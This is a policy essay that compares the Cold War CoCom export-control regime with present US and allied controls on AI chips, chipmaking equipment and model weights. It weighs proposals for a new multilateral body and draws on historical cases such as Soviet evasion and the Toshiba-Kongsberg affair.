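# Where the CoCom analogy breaks down for AI chips and models

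## CoCom and the present controls on AI technology

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the informal body through which the United States and its allies agreed, from 1949 to 1994, which goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence to send listed items to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Each CoCom member had its own controls, and the members met to coordinate them. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that think tanks in both countries have compared the two efforts.

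### What CoCom was

CoCom grew out of talks among the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the founders agreed on its framework in November 1949 and it began work on 1 January 1950. The first seven participants were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists 17 participants. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality.

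CoCom was not based on a treaty. A paper by the CIA describes it as a "gentleman's agreement" without standing in international law, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and the committee could not punish a member that ignored them. It also worked in secret, without which some governments might have had to leave because of pressure at home or because their own laws did not fit the controls.

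The members kept three control lists, which covered munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued little over weapons and reactor parts but a great deal over the industrial list, because it held dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The industrial list had three tiers. Members embargoed goods on the first, sold those on the second only up to a set quantity, and could sell those on the third if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale. The embargo tier held 86 items in November 1949, 285 at its height during the Korean War and 149 in 1976.

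Every decision needed unanimity, which in practice meant that no member objected. This rule applied to the contents of the lists, the choice of target countries and each request for an exception. If a West German firm wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a factory in Poland, its government would put the request to the other members at a weekly meeting in Paris. Each of them would study it at home and recommend full approval, partial approval or refusal. If nobody objected, the West German government could license that one sale. By 1978 the members were approving about a thousand exceptions a year, nearly half of them for American exporters.

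National governments always issued the licences and policed them, and their practices differed a good deal. Galeev and Sastry point out that, of the 17 members, only the United States also controlled re-exports, meaning the resale of a good from the first buyer's country to another.

CoCom also targeted China. During the Korean War its members set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom), whose restrictions were for a time harsher than those on the Soviet Union. They ended the difference in 1957, and in 1985, at American urging, they gave China easier terms than they gave other communist states. Chinese discussions of the present controls tend to refer back to ChinCom and its punitive embargo.

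After the Cold War ended, CoCom's 17 members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the official history of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and is looser. It has 42 members, including Russia, and no designated target countries, and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

### Chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights

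An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. The best-known AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and then send the design to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan.

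The manufacturer builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material according to the pattern. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths of light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) at the shortest. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them all. A step in production is called a chokepoint when so few firms can perform it that withholding it stops the rest.

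Several countries hold key positions in the chip supply chain. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. It also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more. One input is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the finished package and supplies it with data at high speed. South Korean firms make most of it.

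Companies mount the finished chips in servers and link thousands of them in data centres. The chips are used to train models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and to run the trained models for users. Data centres rent out computing power over a network, which the industry calls remote access, so a customer need not own the chips or be in the same country.

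Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called model weights. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model or train it further, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Some developers keep their weights private and sell only access to the model. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Chipmaking machines, chips and model weights differ greatly in how hard they are to hide. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's technicians to keep it running. Chips fit in a shoebox, and weights can be sent across a border electronically. CoCom's industrial list, with headings such as metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment, mainly covered goods that had to be shipped in crates.

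### American controls since 2018

The present controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president broad authority over exports with no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The first Trump administration aimed its restrictions at particular companies, chiefly the Chinese telecommunications firms ZTE and Huawei (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

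On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its controls from particular companies to the whole of China. It restricted sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating there, along with the equipment and software for making such chips in China, and it required American citizens and firms to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant produce them. BIS has said it aims to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. CSIS calls the move a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy, roughly the time that had passed since CoCom closed.

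The United States acted alone at first. In January 2023, Bown wrote in *The Return of Export Controls* that agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments had "proved elusive", and that without it their firms could take over the business that American firms had lost. The three governments then reached an understanding that year. CSIS still calls it a "reported deal", but in June 2023 the Netherlands issued a licence requirement for chipmaking equipment that it had not controlled before, and Japan announced one for 23 types of equipment.

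Nvidia had kept selling chips to China that performed just below the American limits. BIS redrew the limits in October 2023 and extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, to catch goods on their way to China through third parties. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and 140 companies. BIS said the purpose was to "impair the capability" to produce advanced chips. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, in its last days. The framework required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, put model weights on the American control list.

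The second Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the rules, sometimes within months:

- In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.
- In May 2025, days before the worldwide licence requirement was due to start, it announced that it would not enforce it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.
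- In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm that those companies own by half or more. After trade talks with China it suspended that rule until 10 November 2026, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) sets out.
- In January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is stronger than the H20 though not the company's best. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved more than 879,000 chips of this class for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked for, as Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

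The latest moves are towards tighter controls. A BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework and with it the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill.

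Apart from the Dutch and Japanese measures, one government took every step in this sequence on its own authority. CoCom reviewed its lists every few years and needed all its members to agree, so it could hardly have moved so fast or changed course so often.

### How the precedent is supposed to work

An argument from precedent rests on three claims: the earlier policy had a certain result, particular features of the situation produced that result, and the present situation shares those features. A critic can dispute any of the three, but a difference between the two cases matters only if it affects something that produced the earlier result. For example, it may matter a great deal that CoCom's members traded little with their target, but not that they met in Paris.

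Lind and Mastanduno also draw a warning from this history, arguing that if controls ran into trouble even under favourable conditions, they should do worse under poor ones. Their argument needs evidence that CoCom performed badly and that conditions have since become less favourable. It also needs the two cases to be quite similar, because large differences would undermine CoCom's use as a warning as well as its use as a model. They accept this, and call the American efforts against the Soviet Union and China "strikingly similar" in their basic design.

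Four conditions recur in accounts of what made CoCom possible:

- An isolated target. Trade with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies came to at most a tenth of the members' total trade, by Lind and Mastanduno's figures, so an embargo cost them fairly little.
- A shared threat. Nearly all the members belonged to NATO, Japan had its own alliance with the United States, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept the danger of war in view.
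- A dominant leader. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's entire trade with Eastern Europe. The goods that CoCom controlled in those years disproportionately reflected American interests, as Bown points out.
- Controllable goods. The United States and its closest allies made most of the technology that mattered, and much of it took the form of equipment that had to pass through a port or an airfield. Lind and Mastanduno regard the concentration of suppliers, at least, as equally favourable today.

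None of these conditions necessarily holds for China, and each needs to be tested separately. It is also uncertain how much each one contributed, since they arose together and there was only one CoCom. American dominance helped to create CoCom but may not have been needed to sustain it. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East had exceeded American aid, and in 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that any leverage the aid had once given was gone. Yet European and Japanese governments still found CoCom useful, and it lasted another 15 years.

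Three policy views draw on this history. Some want a new CoCom, in which the few states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would agree on a common list and jointly refuse to sell the listed items to China. Others cite CoCom's leaks, growing lists and quarrels as reasons to keep controls narrow and to expect them to delay China at most. A third group would rely on American jurisdiction instead of a committee, mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

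## The case for a new CoCom

The most detailed design for a new CoCom dates from May 2022, five months before BIS restricted chip sales to the whole of China. It was proposed by a research fellow at Georgetown University and a former assistant secretary who had run American export administration from 2010 to 2017. Their proposal grew out of the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February. The United States and its allies had imposed coordinated controls on Russia and Belarus, and within months their officials were sharing information and coordinating enforcement at a level that would normally have taken years to reach.

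Earlier American administrations had hoped for joint controls of this kind on China but had failed to secure them. Allied governments replied that their laws let them control little beyond weapons and the dual-use goods on agreed international lists. The response to Russia showed that they could change those laws. The two proposers feared that the effort would fade unless it was "locked into the laws, policies, schedules, and export control cultures" of the participating countries, which they called techno-democracies.

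### What the 2022 design contains

The new regime would take up a control that met either of two tests. The control could serve a traditional purpose, such as keeping missile parts from a hostile state, that existing regimes can no longer serve because Russia is a member. Or it could address a newer problem outside those regimes' mandates. The proposers had four such problems in mind: China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, weak points in allied supply chains, the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights, and military-civil fusion in China and Russia. In China, military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology and resources between the civilian and military sectors, so even a chip sold to a Chinese internet company can concern a foreign defence ministry.

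This mandate is much broader than CoCom's, and the proposers saw a risk that it would be used for protectionism. They insisted that it should not be, but one of their unanswered questions was how to tell a security control from a trade barrier when the aim is to resist another country's economic strategy.

To join, a country would need laws that let its export control agency control goods not on any existing international list. The laws would also have to let the agency aim controls at named countries, including China and Russia, and at particular users and uses within them. Controls on users and uses matter most for goods that are sold everywhere. No government can usefully ban the export of ordinary servers, for example, but it can forbid its firms to supply them to a weapons laboratory. Most allies had no such powers outside their new measures against Russia. Since legislatures are slow,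 the proposers wanted work to begin at once. Members would also have to hire more technical experts, harmonise their licensing policies and coordinate enforcement.

In return, members would be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls, which restrict what firms in other countries may sell to third countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, for example, a Dutch company that builds a machine with American software may need licences from both Washington and The Hague to sell it to a Chinese factory. If the Netherlands belonged to the regime and applied equivalent controls, the Dutch licence would normally be enough. The United States had already made this bargain with the countries that joined its controls on Russia. Members would also remove many export-control obstacles to trade with one another.

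The exemption is worth something only because the United States claims jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rule. An ally that expected Washington never to use the rule against it would gain little. So the proposal for a committee depends partly on the same American powers that other people would use instead of a committee.

The proposers thought that trying to do everything at once would probably fail, so they suggested a sequence. Willing governments would first sign a common document recording the controls they had already placed on Russia. They would then adopt a charter like the one the United States and the European Union had agreed for their working group on export controls, but with Pacific allies taking part. As a first new measure, they would align their rules on unlisted goods going to military users in countries under an arms embargo. Several governments, including the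 United States, already had some version of this rule for China, so the new regime could show a result quickly without settling the hardest questions about commercial chips.

### Why advocates have given up on Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement already covers dual-use goods, so advocates of a new CoCom have to explain why its 42 members cannot add the missing items to its list. Their main answer is that changes to the list need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in 2026, Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, keeping emerging technologies off the list. The other members cannot expel Russia, because expulsion also needs consensus.

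CoCom also required unanimity, which advocates sometimes overlook when they blame consensus for Wassenaar's paralysis. The two regimes differed partly in membership, since CoCom never admitted a state it was trying to restrain, and partly in the effect of a veto. Once CoCom had embargoed an item, every member had to agree to any exception, so a single objection blocked a sale, whereas in Wassenaar a single objection prevents a control from being adopted. A new regime that kept CoCom's rule would make exceptions hard to get, but it would still need every member's consent to add an item to the list.

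Wassenaar's founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, and provides that it will not impede genuine civil transactions. The arrangement's purpose is to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and related technology. A control meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced AI models would fit badly with the provisions on targeting states and impeding civil transactions, even if Russia were no longer a member.

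Finally, each member makes its own decision on every licence. Members have no veto over one another's exports and mainly exchange reports on sales every six months (Marks 2023, *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*). One government can therefore block the sale of a machine to a Chinese factory while another approves the sale of a similar one, without either breaking a rule.

A group of Wassenaar members can still go further on its own. Wassenaar sets a minimum, and the United States has added a great deal to it. Many allies could add little, though, because their own laws tied their powers to the international lists. The legal powers in the 2022 design were meant to fix this problem, and they would do so with or without a committee. The Dutch government controlled extra chipmaking equipment in 2023 without one. The advocates' argument for a committee therefore depends less on what allies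 can control than on whether they act at the same time.

### The DUV machines that China bought in time

The best evidence on timing in the case for a new CoCom concerns immersion DUV lithography machines, which chipmakers use to make both processors and memory. These machines print through a thin layer of water, which lets them draw finer patterns than they could through air. According to Just Security, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in 2023 to bar sales of the most advanced of these machines to China and to require licences for older models.

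The Dutch government did not fully align its own rules at first. Its June 2023 licence requirement left the older models effectively uncontrolled, and the government did not extend controls to them until September 2024. Chinese firms knew that restrictions were coming and rushed to stockpile the machines while they could. They have since used them for multi-patterning, in which a factory splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints these in turn, slightly offset, so that the finished lines sit closer together than a single exposure could place them. The method takes more steps and is more prone to error than printing with EUV light, but it has let Chinese firms make more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise produce.

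When governments announce a control before they can enforce it, buyers have a reason to hurry. A factory that had planned to buy ten machines over five years will try to buy all ten at once, and the seller has little reason to refuse because it is about to lose the customer. The damage depends on how much time passes between announcement and enforcement, and on how many machines the supplier can deliver in that time. Here the gap lasted more than a year. If the three governments had issued the same rule for the same models on the day they made their agreement public, Chinese buyers would not have had that time to act on the news.

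Faster American action could not have made up for the Dutch delay. ASML is the main supplier of immersion DUV machines and the Japanese company Nikon makes the rest, so a ban on exports from the United States would not have stopped their sale. Washington would have had to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to act or claim jurisdiction over their companies' sales.

The delay was also partly a matter of policy. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a pattern in which the United States adopts stricter controls first and gives the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. A similar gap remained in 2026, when American toolmakers were barred from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron were still allowed to, even where their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine. Lithography machines need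 regular maintenance, so continued servicing makes any stockpile of them more valuable.

The episode is good evidence for simultaneous controls but weaker evidence for a committee. Just Security gives no figure for the machines that Chinese firms bought in the gap, so its account doesn't show how much of China's later chip production depended on them. To close the gap, a committee's members would still have had to agree on the exact models, keep the talks secret and have legal powers ready to use on the chosen day. CoCom worked in secret and from common lists, but its members still wrote and enforced their own rules.

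A committee might even have lengthened the wait. The Dutch government accepted controls on the newest machines first and on older ones later. If asked to accept both at once, it might have held out longer or agreed to less. Bhandari (2024), in *COCOM 2.0*, favours a new regime but concedes that a process with many participants could be slow to reach major decisions, and that the targeted firms would probably stockpile in the meantime. They could stockpile only if they heard about the talks, so secrecy is nearly as important as speed.

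### Three later versions

Later proposals keep the idea of coordinated controls but differ on who should coordinate them. Bhandari, a fellow at the research institute Carnegie India, wanted a consultative forum where allies could discuss American measures before they took effect. The Just Security article calls for a "CoCom 2.0" confined to one industry. A bill in the US Congress, the *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), usually called the STRIDE Act, would require the State Department to seek aligned controls from other chip-producing countries. The table compares all three with the 2022 design and describes the bill as introduced in November 2025.

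| | 2022 design | Bhandari | Just Security | STRIDE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would belong | An unnamed core of techno-democracies in Europe and the Pacific | Allies, plus countries that make no chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | No formal members; the State Department would approach countries with significant chip industries |
| What they would control | Goods, users and uses that existing regimes cannot cover | High-technology exports, chiefly chips and the machines that make them | Chipmaking equipment first, later the whole chip supply chain | Equipment and its parts, design software, materials, servicing and technical help |
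| Who could veto | No voting rule | No voting rule; chip firms could comment as observers | No voting rule; membership is voluntary | No foreign government; the Secretary of State judges whether others do enough |
| What members would gain | Exemption from most American extraterritorial controls and easier trade with one another | A say before new rules appear and a view of how Washington decides | Equal rules for competing firms, and possibly better trade terms | Networks of trusted suppliers, and no American penalties |

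Bhandari proposes the widest membership because of smuggling and resale. Chinese firms may have got round the October 2022 rules by setting up subsidiaries in third countries. Bhandari points to Singapore, where the sales of some leading American chip firms rose fivefold in a year. A committee of only the countries that produce chipmaking equipment would leave out the places through which finished chips might pass, as well as the companies that know the products best. Nvidia designed chips just below the American limits, and Bhandari hopes that letting chip firms attend as observers would give governments better technical advice before they set such limits.

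However, the two additions would make it harder to act by surprise. Each extra government could leak news of a coming control. A chip firm that hears about a rule months in advance can bring its Chinese sales forward, as its customers would want. Such a forum would be better suited to policing existing controls than to drafting new ones.

The six members proposed in the Just Security article hold most of the technology needed to make chipmaking equipment. Taiwan's inclusion would be new, since it has belonged to neither CoCom nor Wassenaar. The article also gives the fullest account of what members would gain. American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would face the same rules, so none would lose Chinese orders to the others. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's DUV machines.

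A new CoCom would also have a legal benefit. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating there from complying with extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified. ASML could then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. If the Netherlands imposed the same restriction under its own law, ASML would be obeying its own government and the American rule would be redundant. Just Security concludes that China would lose its basis for using the regulations against foreign firms, and that joining would assert a member's sovereignty rather than surrender it. This argument covers only these regulations, however, and China could still find other ways to punish a country whose own laws cut off Chinese chipmakers.

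The article suggests trade agreements as a further inducement. It cites one between the United States and Taiwan, which gives Taiwan better access to the American market and obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. For countries that still refuse, the article supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American controls to their equipment makers. Congress also backed the original CoCom with a threat, made in the Battle Act of 1951, to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc.

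The STRIDE Act as introduced falls well short of creating the coordinating body that Just Security calls for, although Just Security says it would in effect do so. The bill provides for no committee, charter or common list, and gives other governments no part in decisions. The Secretary of State would seek agreement with other countries on equipment, materials, design software and servicing, and would regularly assess whether each country was doing enough. If the Secretary found that one was not, he or she would have to ask the Commerce Department to convene a review board to draw up and carry out a plan within 21 days. The State Department would recommend to that board how to apply the foreign direct product rule to the country's products, and which of its companies to add to the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

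An ally would therefore negotiate with a government that had already decided the result it wanted and would judge whether the ally had delivered it. The bill's opening statement explicitly describes multilateral coordination as a way to amplify American controls, and it credits the foreign direct product rule with preventing evasion. CoCom's smaller members had a formal right to say no, but under the STRIDE Act a refusal would start a process leading towards American restrictions.

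The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 44 votes to none on 22 April 2026, but neither chamber has passed it, according to FastDemocracy's *STRIDE Act*. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported in early December as cleared for the annual defence bill. The United States does have a looser grouping with some of the same countries, called Pax Silica, but it is a partnership on AI supply chains, not a body for agreeing export controls.

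The 2022 design, Bhandari and Just Security do not address voting, but this may matter less than it seems. In a small group of suppliers, any country that makes something the others cannot replace has a veto in practice. CoCom's embargo would have lost little if Luxembourg had left, but a lithography regime without the Netherlands would have little left to control, whatever its voting rules. Limiting membership to six makes talks easier to arrange but gives each government more power to delay them.

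### The differences that advocates concede

Advocates do not think the Cold War embargo can simply be repeated. Marks argues for a new CoCom but calls the kind of controls its members once imposed "impossible" for China, because Western economies are now too closely tied to it. He also credits CoCom with only part of its targets' isolation. Stalin kept the Soviet Union and its satellites out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and neither they nor China sought open trade with the West. The embargo added to the isolation that the communist governments had imposed on themselves, which China no longer does.

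He answers that a new CoCom would have a shorter list, controlling chokepoints and leaving most trade alone, so members would lose less business with China than under a broad embargo. Bhandari takes a similar view, conceding that some will find a new CoCom far-fetched because of China's place in global supply chains, but still preferring it to American measures that allies may learn about only once they are issued. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A shorter list would reduce the total cost of the controls without spreading it evenly, since lithography controls would fall mainly on the Netherlands and Japan.

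The 2022 proposal conceded that members would not share a sense of danger. It said that few problems are as clear as one country's invasion of another, and that the issues raised by China are "far more complex". It expected different groups of countries to align on different technologies. The controls on Russia that created the opportunity for the proposal are thus a weak guide to what the same governments would accept against China. Marks doubted in 2023 that European governments would go as far as the United States, and cited President Macron's call for Europe not to be "America's followers" on China. The Dutch cabinet has since opposed the MATCH Act as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty.

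The advocates want stronger enforcement than CoCom had. Marks acknowledges that CoCom left each member to police its own exporters, and proposes that Congress let American exporters sue anyone who evades the controls for three times their losses. A firm that lost an order because it obeyed the rules would then have a reason to pursue the competitor that broke them. But the suits would go to American courts under American law, so a foreign company accused of breaking its own country's export rules would have to defend itself in the United States. This would bring back the extraterritorial reach that members were supposed to be exempt from under the 2022 design.

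## The case that CoCom's own record argues against a successor

Lind and Mastanduno, who teach government at Dartmouth College, think CoCom's trouble went deeper than weak enforcement, which advocates of a successor treat as a fault that better rules could fix. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* they argue that export controls tend to widen over time, that a wider list is harder to enforce and gives allied firms more reason to cheat, and that the United States then quarrels with its allies over the cheating. Since CoCom had all these troubles under fairly favourable conditions, they expect joint controls on China to be even harder to sustain. However, the evidence on how badly CoCom did is thin.

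### How a short list grows

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the present controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on few technologies. CoCom's members also wanted a short list, so that most trade could continue, but the list grew. Lind and Mastanduno attribute this partly to the overlap between military and civilian technology. In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued that the United States should worry less about products than about the knowledge needed to design and make them. Officials can sometimes establish that a machine is going to a tank factory, but knowing how to make circuits is as useful for televisions as for tanks. The department then listed critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including software and sensors, and American officials pressed CoCom's other members to adopt the wider controls.

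American presidents also used controls for purposes their allies had not agreed to. Carter and Reagan tightened them in response to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland, while State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax them in return for progress on arms control. Exporters complained they could not plan around this "light switch" diplomacy.

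Domestic politics pushed mainly towards tighter rules. Some of the trucks that carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979 came from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. Members of Congress publicised the trucks, and officials learned to refuse exports when in doubt. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace firms. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno predicted that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would bring pressure to deny China almost everything possible.

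But the embargo tier of CoCom's own list grew during the Korean War and had then shrunk by about half by 1976. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington generally deferred to allies who wanted a narrow embargo. The number of items is a rough measure, since one heading can cover a single machine or a whole industry. Still, it suggests that crises lengthened the list and that allied pressure helped to shorten it, which is a point in favour of having a committee.

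The current controls have followed a similarly uneven course. A former Biden official told the two scholars, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." The scholars expected the second Trump administration to extend the controls further. The administration has since made it easier to sell H200 chips to China and harder for Chinese firms to rent chips remotely. The easing fits the scholars' warning about using controls for other ends better than their warning about the controls growing. On the Texas National Security Review podcast, Mastanduno said allies suspected the United States of improving its trade position at their expense when Washington asked them to restrict sales, then offered to loosen its own controls if China sold it critical minerals and bought more American soybeans.

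### How the Soviet Union got round the embargo

Much of what Western governments know about Soviet evasion comes from the Farewell papers, which a source inside the KGB's technology directorate passed to the West. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. In one, the commission that oversaw weapons development gathered designers' requests for single items or documents, such as an American missile computer or the plans for a radar. It then assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. In the other, the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production machinery in bulk for Soviet factories.

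Hired middlemen did much of the bulk buying. Richard Mueller, a West German, ran more than 75 firms in six countries and met his Soviet customers in Moscow, beyond the reach of Western police. In late 1983 he tried to send them seven large American VAX computers, which he had bought through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany. The Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. The department counted over 300 firms in more than 30 countries involved in such diversions. It noted that the Soviet buyers paid lucrative but not outrageous prices, which suggests that the embargo made the equipment more expensive but still obtainable.

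In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 per cent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. Lind and Mastanduno cite this figure as a sign of CoCom's limits. But the figure covers only technology that the Soviet Union obtained, so it can't show how much the country failed to obtain. If CoCom had stopped every legal sale, the share obtained through spies would have been close to 100 per cent.

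Other figures from the Farewell papers are more useful. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the items they acquired between 1976 and 1980 were under national security export controls, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, so the controls leaked badly. Yet the US Department of Defense found that Soviet agencies met only about a third of the designers' requests, wholly or partly, in a given year, and took this as a strong sign that export controls and other security measures were having an effect. Some of these failures were only delays, because the agencies kept trying to meet the remaining requests.

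Governments approved other exports. The Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions during the détente of the 1970s, the other members did too.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In CoCom's best-known scandal, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines. Soviet shipyards wanted milling machines that could cut large propellers smoothly, because a smoother propeller makes less noise. Such machines move the cutting tool and the workpiece along or around several axes at once, and more axes allow more complex curves. CoCom forbade the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes.

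Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, had turned down Soviet requests for such machines. Lind and Mastanduno recount that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones in violation of the rules. According to a report quoted in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the company's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

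King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists sales of four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million in April 1981 and four five-axis machines for $10.7 million in April 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computers and software to control the machines. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two independent axes. Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its computers were for less sophisticated equipment. Both ministries believed them and approved the exports. CoCom left licensing to its members, so its controls depended on each ministry's ability to catch false descriptions.

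The United States took about a year to get Japan to admit what had happened. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Washington first raised the matter in 1986, and the Japanese government denied it. After the Americans presented their evidence to CoCom in January 1987, Norway began a serious investigation, and by July Japan had conceded. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Congress passed sanctions against the firms in August 1988. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only over the parts and software that followed the original sales. The time limit for prosecuting the sales themselves had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

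Several firms besides Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The French sales show how cheating spreads. A firm that obeys an embargo loses business, and it has little reason to obey once it believes that its competitors are taking the orders. The French government later said that its firms' machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well."

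The damage is hard to establish. King's College London gives estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces a $30 billion estimate mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

Galeev and Sastry point out that no other case of evasion drew such a strong American response, and they attribute this partly to fear of Japanese competition. The CIA officer's account supports them. Some people in Congress used the intelligence to stir up anger against Japan over the trade deficit, while many in the Defense Department used it to argue for more spending on submarines. But State and Defense officials also used the intelligence to press for better enforcement, and Japan revised its export procedures, so the quarrel did CoCom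 some good. The 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, in which European governments told their firms to defy American sanctions, is better evidence for Lind and Mastanduno's claim that joint controls can damage alliances.

### Whether CoCom slowed the Soviet Union down

Measuring CoCom's effect would require comparing the American technological lead under the embargo with the lead that would have existed without it. Nobody could observe the lead without an embargo, and officials disagreed even about the actual one. In 1985 the US Department of Defense reported that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed the change largely to more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired, legally and illegally. A year later, Merton reports, the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry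 was eight or nine years behind. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, thought that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of only two to five years.

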